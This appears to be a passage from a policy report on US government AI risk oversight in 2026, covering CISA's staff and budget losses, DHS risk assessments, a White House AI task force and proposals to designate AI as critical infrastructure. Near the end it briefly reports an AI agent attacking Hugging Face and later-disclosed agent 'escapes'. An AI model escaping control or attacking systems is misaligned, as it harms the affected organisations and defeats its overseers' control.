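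Outside groups are also seeking government records on AI through the courts. On September 1, Protect Democracy (2026) filed papers in a Freedom of Information Act case about AI and authoritarian risk, a broader subject than model testing.

Government testers also withhold their results. Developers may publish their own accounts of the findings, but they can choose what to include. A city planning its emergency services, for example, can't learn from CAISI whether the newest models give more help with a chemical attack than last year's did.

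### The question put to DHS

Testing a model covers only part of what Executive Order 14110 directed DHS to study about CBRN threats. If CAISI found that a new model gave accurate advice on growing a dangerous virus, judging the threat to the country would also require knowing whether someone with that advice could buy the DNA and do the laboratory work, and whether anyone would notice in time. CWMD tried to consider these questions together in its 2024 report.

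The tests supply the measurements that the 2024 report lacked, and CAISI can repeat them on each new model. The government has a fairly active testing program but no known recent assessment in which to use the results. With both, it would be better informed than it was under Biden.

Infrastructure has the same gap. The NSA's benchmark can show that a model is very good at breaking into computers, but not which water utilities still run software it could break into, or how many towns would lose water if it did. Those questions were closer to the purpose of the yearly sector assessments, which have stalled.

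The 2026 framework is also narrower than the work it partly replaces. Its benchmark measures hacking ability, so a model that is mediocre at cyberattacks but excellent at biology could fall below the threshold. CAISI's voluntary agreements would then be the main federal check before release. The Congressional Research Service sees Executive Order 14409 as part of a continuing shift from AI safety toward AI security. It also says the framework could miss dangers even in hacking if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or 30 days is too short.

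TRAINS is the group most likely to produce a broader answer. Its members include the agencies that know about weapons, disease and infrastructure, and it planned from the start to conduct joint risk assessments. It may already have produced some that are classified. DHS receives findings through the group and could combine them with what it knows about attackers, borders and emergency response. No president has ordered it to do so since January 20, 2025.

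## Can CISA still do this work, and who leads it now?

CISA still publishes AI security guidance and has several jobs under Trump's June 2026 order. But it lost nearly 30 percent of its staff in 2025, including AI specialists, and has had no Senate-confirmed director since Trump returned to office. The White House now leads on AI risk through a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force should report in February 2027, and none of its known members comes from CISA or any other part of DHS.

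### Staff and leadership

CISA had 3,387 employees just before Trump's inauguration and 2,389 in mid-December 2025, a loss of 998 people. Representative Bennie Thompson entered these figures into the record of a House hearing in January 2026. CyberScoop reported that they closely matched the numbers in the testimony of Madhu Gottumukkala, then CISA's acting director.

Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) attributes CISA's staff losses to buyouts and budget cuts. Transfers explain only a small part of them. CISA sent 70 people to other DHS offices over the year and received about 30 in return, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA’s acting chief says 70 staff were reassigned to other DHS offices* (2026).

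Later figures are harder to compare, because some count employees and others count positions, which can be vacant.

| Date or proposal | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 3,387 | Employees |
| Mid-December 2025 | 2,389 | Employees |
| Before the fiscal 2027 budget request | 3,732 | Positions |
| Fiscal 2027 budget request | 2,865 | Positions |
| DHS Secretary Markwayne Mullin's target, June 2026 | 2,800 | Employees |

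The fiscal 2027 request would abolish 867 positions, almost as many as the number of employees CISA lost in 2025. It would still leave CISA with 476 more positions than it had employees in December 2025, so most of the abolished positions would probably be vacant. The main effect would then be to make much of the 2025 reduction permanent.

Mullin's target of 2,800 raises the same problem. Daily Security Review's *CISA Faces $700M More Cuts as Mullin Signals Restructure* describes it as well below the current headcount, but it is about 400 above the December figure. Unless CISA had hired very quickly in the first half of 2026, the article must be comparing the target with the number of positions, not employees. If so, Mullin was proposing to restore some of the staff CISA had lost.

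In March 2026, Nick Andersen, who had replaced Gottumukkala as acting director, announced that CISA planned to hire more than 300 people, according to an August letter to GAO from Rep. Walkinshaw's office (2026). By September, CISA was close to filling hundreds of vacancies. If CISA hired 300 people and nobody else left, it would have about 2,700 employees, a fifth fewer than in January 2025.

Andersen wants many of the new infrastructure experts to be generalists, and told reporters that he needed people who could "pivot from day to day" (Geller, 2026, *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*). This could suit work on AI risk, since banks, hospitals and water utilities may all buy the same AI product. But judging what happens when that product fails at a water treatment plant requires someone who knows the plant. CISA can often borrow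 such a person from another department, but not for the sectors it manages itself.

The lack of a permanent director may slow the recovery. Trump's nominee, Sean Plankey, withdrew in 2026, and Axios reported that Trump had not named anyone else by late May. Andersen was still acting director in November. Mullin told a House subcommittee in June that rebuilding the workforce would take about 12 months, possibly longer, after the Senate confirmed a new director. On that timeline, even if the Senate confirmed someone in January 2027, the rebuilding would not finish until 2028.

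CISA has also lost experience that new recruits can't quickly replace. The Brennan Center wrote that the administration had forced out nearly all of CISA's senior career officials. They would normally know which Energy Department official to call about a strange failure at a power company, and what went wrong the last time.

### Budgets enacted and proposed

Employees left before Congress had agreed to shrink the agency. For fiscal 2026, the administration proposed cutting about 1,000 positions, according to Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions* (2025). Congress did not finish that year's DHS budget until April 30, 2026, more than four months after the December headcount. Congress gave CISA's main operating account $2.38 billion, according to AFCEA.

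For fiscal 2027, the administration proposed about $700 million in program cuts at CISA, but the agency's budget would shrink by much less because the request would also move other work and money into CISA, including some of CWMD's former functions. Critics often quote the $700 million figure as the budget reduction. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget* (2026) puts the net cut at about $360 million. AFCEA puts it at more than $385 million, which would leave CISA with a total of $2.49 billion.

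Even with a smaller net cut, CISA could become less able to study AI risk if it gains money for radiation detectors but loses money for analyzing infrastructure.

The 2027 cuts are still a proposal. Congress has funded the government through stopgap bills since the fiscal year began on October 1, 2026.

### Which cuts affected AI risk work?

Three groups at CISA mattered most to the work under Executive Order 14110: its AI staff, the National Risk Management Center, and the teams that deal with companies and other governments. The AI staff have clearly suffered. The most specific evidence about the other two concerns cuts the administration proposed.

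Lisa Einstein became CISA's first chief AI officer in August 2024. She had helped write the agency's AI roadmap and led the software pilot that Biden's order required, according to Axios' *CISA names first-ever chief AI officer* (2024). She had also helped run the first government and industry exercise on an AI security incident. She left in 2025, and as of May 2026 CISA had not replaced her. Cybersecurity Dive reported that key experts in AI security were among the more than 1,000 people who had left the agency.

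CISA did not get early access to Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed officials in April 2026. Other agencies received it first, according to Axios. CISA therefore had to rely on other people's accounts of what the model could do when utilities and banks were likely to ask. The June order gave CISA a formal role in the government's early-access program.

The National Risk Management Center studies dangers that cross from one sector to another, such as a power failure that shuts down water pumps. In its 2026 budget request, the administration proposed cutting 35 positions and $70 million from the center by "eliminating initiative planning and coordination efforts". It argued that the center should focus on supporting the agencies responsible for each sector.

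That reasoning fits poorly with the AI assessments, which supported those agencies and consisted largely of planning and coordination. CISA wrote the template, ran workshops and compared the results.

The 2027 budget request would cut further into technical analysis. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the National Infrastructure Simulation and Analysis Center would lose $18.5 million, most of its budget. It develops software for analyzing risks across sectors, including risks from emerging technologies. Another part of the risk center does strategic analysis and would lose more than half of its $64 million budget.

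If Congress approves this cut, it would probably damage future AI risk work more than any other cut in the request. If hospitals, a regional power company and several 911 call centers all depended on one AI service, somebody would have to model how an outage would affect all of them at once, including whether the hospitals' backup plans assume that the 911 centers still work. Each sector's agency sees only part of that problem.

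The administration's 2027 budget request, published in April, would also close the offices that manage CISA's councils with industry, along with other outreach and international offices, according to MeriTalk. In July, DHS established ANCHOR-CI, which makes CISA responsible for choosing the members of a new set of councils. It isn't clear who would do that work if Congress closed the offices.

Even without that cut, companies had found it harder to know whom at CISA to share threat intelligence with, an industry source told Axios. The source said the remaining employees also seemed less free than before to work with industry or coordinate across agencies.

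| Change | Made or proposed? | Connection to AI risk work |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 998 employees in 2025 | Made | AI security experts were among those who left |
| No new chief AI officer | Vacant as of May 2026 | Direct |
| No initial access to Mythos | Happened in spring 2026 | Direct |
| $70 million less for the National Risk Management Center | Proposed for 2026 | Would have reduced coordination across sectors |
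| Cuts to infrastructure modeling and strategic analysis | Proposed for 2027 | Would reduce analysis of emerging technologies |
| Closure of offices that manage industry councils | Proposed for 2027 | Would make it harder to consult operators about AI |
| End of funding for the Multi-State ISAC | Made in September 2025 | Indirect |

No public evidence shows that CISA canceled a particular AI project for lack of staff. DHS blames the delay in the sector assessments on the unfinished review of infrastructure policy, and Andersen gave other reasons for the slow work on the AI-ISAC. Staff shortages may have contributed to both, but the first round of assessments was weak even when CISA had its full staff. More staff alone would not restart the assessments or fix their method.

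A lapse in DHS funding also interrupted CISA's work in early 2026. Gottumukkala testified to a House subcommittee on February 11 about the possible effects of a shutdown on CISA (*Oversight Hearing*, 2026), and in March the agency's website carried a notice that nobody was actively managing the site. The lapse may have caused some delays that look like neglect of AI.

### The Multi-State ISAC

The Multi-State ISAC shares warnings about cyberattacks with state, local, tribal and territorial governments. The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, runs it. For many years CISA paid for much of its work, so small towns could get alerts and basic monitoring for free.

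CISA cut about $10 million from this support in March 2025, then let its agreement with the nonprofit end on September 30. The agency said the agreement had reached its planned end and that it would support local governments directly, through grants, free tools and its own advisers. The Multi-State ISAC continued operating by charging for membership.

CISA's argument has some merit. A federal agency doesn't have to pay an outside organization to pass on warnings it can send directly, and members who pay may hold the center to a higher standard. But CISA was promising more direct help while losing the staff who would provide it. Fees also tend to exclude the governments with the least money. The *America Exposed Report* (2025), from the advocacy group Issue One, described local operators as having to "fight nation-state actors on municipal budgets."

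This was a general cybersecurity cut that was not prompted by AI. It still affects AI risk because cities and counties own many American water systems. A town that leaves the Multi-State ISAC to save money may not hear that criminals are using AI-generated calls against its neighbors, and it may have nowhere obvious to report the calls it receives. The main law protecting companies that share threat information also lapsed the same night.

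### Had CISA strayed from its mission?

The administration argues that CISA had become distracted from protecting federal networks and critical infrastructure. It objects mainly to the agency's past efforts against election disinformation, which Trump and many Republicans regard as censorship. Kristi Noem, then the DHS secretary, said CISA should not act as a "Ministry of Truth", according to The Cipher Brief's *Cyber experts urge U.S. officials to speed up reorganization efforts*.

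OMB made the same case for the 2027 cuts. According to CyberMaterial's *White House slashes CISA funding*, OMB accused CISA of putting self-promotion and censorship ahead of its security duties, and of inefficient management that may have put national systems at risk. The administration also believes that some of CISA's services duplicate other programs and that others, such as school safety, are the states' responsibility.

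Gottumukkala defended the smaller workforce in January 2026. He told the House Homeland Security Committee that the workforce CISA needed was "not a larger one, but a more capable and skilled one", and that "we have the staff that we need", Utility Dive reported. He also said that CISA would keep hiring for its most important roles. But two months later Andersen announced more than 300 jobs, which suggests that the agency had lost people it needed.

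Jen Easterly, who directed CISA under Biden, replied that election security was an important part of protecting infrastructure. But even if the administration is right about disinformation, that doesn't explain why CISA needed fewer AI security experts or less modeling of how a failure in one sector spreads to others. That work is close to the core mission the administration says it wants to restore.

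Politics may explain part of the difference. A source familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that the president associates CISA with Chris Krebs, its first director, and his statements about the security of the 2020 election. If so, the agency's AI specialists were affected by a dispute unrelated to their work.

Some experts quoted by Axios also questioned how well CISA had protected infrastructure before the cuts. A smaller agency with clearer priorities could conceivably do better. But Michael Daniel, the former White House cyber coordinator, said CISA now lacked "the bench strength" to help policymakers understand how threats were changing and how industry was responding. The administration's complaint about past priorities does not address this practical objection.

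### What CISA has continued to do

CISA has kept publishing technical advice on AI, usually with other agencies and foreign governments. In May 2025, it issued guidance with the NSA, the FBI and several allies on protecting the data used to train and run AI systems. The guidance explains how to trace where data came from, detect tampering, and watch for "drift", in which a system becomes less accurate because new data no longer resemble the data it learned from.

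A December 2025 guide comes closer to the infrastructure work done under Biden. CISA and Australia's cyber agency led a group of governments in writing it for organizations that use AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. It advises operators to understand how AI can fail, decide whether they have good reason to use it, assign responsibility for it, and keep human oversight and safe ways to shut it off.

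Under this approach, for example, a water utility that wanted AI to adjust the chlorine in its supply would first ask whether an ordinary control system could do the job. If it chose AI, it would test the system away from the live plant, set dose limits that the AI could not change, and train staff to take over manually. These precautions help if a hacker manipulates the AI or if the AI makes a mistake.

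The guide therefore updates only part of DHS's April 2024 guidelines, which also covered AI that malfunctions without an attacker. It has no new survey of how each sector uses AI, and an operator still can't learn from it which failures are most likely.

CISA continued this work in 2026 by advising on how to rank software flaws that AI finds. In October it issued guidance for developers of frontier models.

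The agency also has operational jobs under Executive Order 14409. In June, soon after Trump signed the order, Andersen told a conference that CISA would give federal agencies access to particular AI platforms by the end of that week. He divided the government's work into areas such as helping developers secure their models, using AI to defend networks, and helping businesses and states govern their use of AI, and said CISA would have "a foot in every single one". He also invited skeptics to search the order for the agency's name.

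The order mentions CISA often, as Andersen said, but CISA only helps the Treasury with the vulnerability clearinghouse and advises the NSA on the classified benchmark. In May, one industry source described the agency as "at the table, not in the game". Axios, writing about a draft of the order, described the clearinghouse plan as a shift away from CISA's central role in finding software flaws and warning people about them.

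A reduced agency can also publish guidance more easily than it can assess risk. A few specialists can write a good technical guide, and foreign partners can share the work. A sector assessment requires people in nine agencies to collect information, use a common method and repeat the process. CISA's recent publications are good evidence that it still has expertise in AI security, but weaker evidence that it could run another full round of assessments.

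CISA acknowledges the problem in its plans. In October, it released a strategy that sets a yearlong schedule for reviewing its capabilities and reporting progress (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). In November, it told staff which information senior officials need about serious threats, the country's readiness and CISA's capacity to act (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*). Both could eventually help with AI, though neither is known to restore the old AI staff or the chief AI officer's post.

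### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a federal AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred name for the technology. He put Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge.

The Associated Press named three other members:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
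- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment policy

*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists as members the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. It names Ferguson and Clayton as co-leaders. Michael has since become vice chair. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

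Trump told the task force to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI and to handle the government's contact with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations. The task force will consult these outsiders, whereas some of them had seats on the old AI Safety and Security Board. Trump did not say what powers the task force would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

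Its first concrete task is a report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Ruberry confirms the 120-day deadline. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) says the period began when the task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15. That makes the report due on February 12, 2027. Counting from Trump's announcement would make it due on February 1.

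At the same meeting, the task force agreed to commission a separate report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of outside experts. It will evaluate AI risk in three areas:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, meaning those with both peaceful and harmful uses
- control of AI models and accountability for them

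The first two areas closely match the subjects Biden's order assigned to DHS. This is the clearest sign since January 2025 that the White House wants a new general assessment of these risks rather than tests of particular models. An outside council can bring in strong scientists and may criticize agencies more freely than a department would. But it lacks regular access to the operators of thousands of water systems and power plants, and one report would not replace a yearly assessment of every sector.

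The council's report could still improve on the first sector assessments if it includes estimates of how likely different failures are. The council would need data from operators and the agencies that work with them, and CISA, even in its reduced state, is the obvious agency to ask.

The latest known meeting, on November 12, covered how AI developers and infrastructure operators report incidents, and Michael described progress on the standards for developers. Recent disclosures show the need for such reporting. After OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face in the summer, AI companies disclosed a series of similar escapes, often weeks or months later, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. In some cases, they did so only after independent researchers had found the escapes.

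The meeting is not known to have produced a decision. With more than two months left before the deadline, it is too early to judge the task force by its results.

### Why CISA's absence matters

CISA has been missing from the task force's public work from the start. Geller (2026) noted this in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* the day after Trump's announcement, and the agency was still missing from public discussions in early November. It may be contributing privately, since civil servants often prepare papers for meetings they don't attend, but operators can't tell whether it has any influence over the task force's decisions.

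The task force's membership explains why experts worry about its dealings with infrastructure operators. The Treasury knows the banks and the Pentagon knows its contractors, but no known member regularly deals with rural hospitals, water utilities or local emergency services. Even after its losses, CISA still has advisers who work regularly with these organizations.

Trust is another difficulty. Organizations mostly work with CISA voluntarily, so a company can call it during an attack without expecting a fine. But the FTC can take companies to court over poor data security, so an operator's lawyers may hesitate to describe a serious weakness to a task force that the FTC's chairman helps to lead, whatever he intends. The task force could reduce this concern by having CISA receive the reports and strictly limiting who else can use them.

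One argument for putting the White House in charge is that AI risk involves intelligence, defense, trade, banking and public health, and no DHS agency can easily settle a dispute between the Pentagon and the Treasury. Clayton's group answers directly to the president and his chief of staff, so it can get a decision faster than CISA could. It may also see classified evidence about what foreign governments are doing with AI.

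Under this arrangement, somebody still has to carry out the task force's decisions. If it decided that every hospital should check a certain AI tool within a week, somebody would have to find the hospitals, explain the problem in terms their technicians can use, answer questions and collect the results. Suzanne Spaulding, who led the DHS office that became CISA, told Axios that the agency should also help develop such plans and "not be expected to sit back and wait" for orders. Involving CISA early would help the task force avoid asking for something that a small hospital cannot do.

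### Proposals to give DHS or CISA the lead

Some people outside the administration want DHS to have a larger role. In May 2026, Senator Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, asked DHS for a plan on AI threats. DHS is not known to have answered publicly. Schumer can't force DHS to write a plan while his party is in the minority, but Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, and its committees could then call DHS officials to explain what they have done.

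In August, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation made a more ambitious proposal, asking the government to declare AI a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as the lead agency. Johnson reports that the sector would include the most advanced models and their weights, the systems used to evaluate them, data centers, and specialized chips.

The nonprofit's Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov argue that AI already has the features of critical infrastructure. Public and private services depend on a small number of models, so one attack could spread across several sectors at once. The threat is also physical. Iranian drones have struck Amazon data centers, and Maksimov considers similar facilities in the United States very vulnerable.

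She favors CISA because it already manages eight sectors and has experience with security problems that affect more than one of them. The designation would give AI companies easier access to federal help, often free, including threat intelligence, security software and support after an attack. It would also give the government a fixed point of contact with the industry, which it now reaches through the Commerce Department, the Treasury, the NSA and the White House.

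Matt Hayden, a former DHS assistant secretary, expects the most advanced models to count as critical infrastructure eventually. But he told Johnson that the government could cover them through an existing sector, such as information technology, and pointed out that the space and cloud computing industries have asked for their own designations too. He also predicted that agencies would fight over who leads on AI security. The Treasury already runs Gold Eagle and Commerce runs CAISI, so either could argue that it has a better claim than CISA.

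CISA's capacity is also a problem. Companies in a new sector would expect services from an agency that is still replacing the people it lost, and designating the sector would not in itself provide funding. If Congress created the sector without adding staff, CISA might have to move advisers from dams or chemical plants to help some of the richest companies in the world.

The proposal would also address only part of the original task. An assessment of an AI sector would mainly cover threats to AI companies, such as the theft of a model or an attack on a data center, whereas Executive Order 14110 called for assessing the risks AI posed to other sectors. A badly designed AI tool can harm a power company even when the developer's data center is secure, so the Energy Department would still have to examine how power companies use AI.

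The administration could settle both questions in the unfinished review of NSM-22, the policy that confirmed the current 16 sectors. It could add an AI sector or assign AI companies to an existing one, and separately require every sector's lead agency to assess its own use of AI. The White House has not said publicly whether it is considering either.
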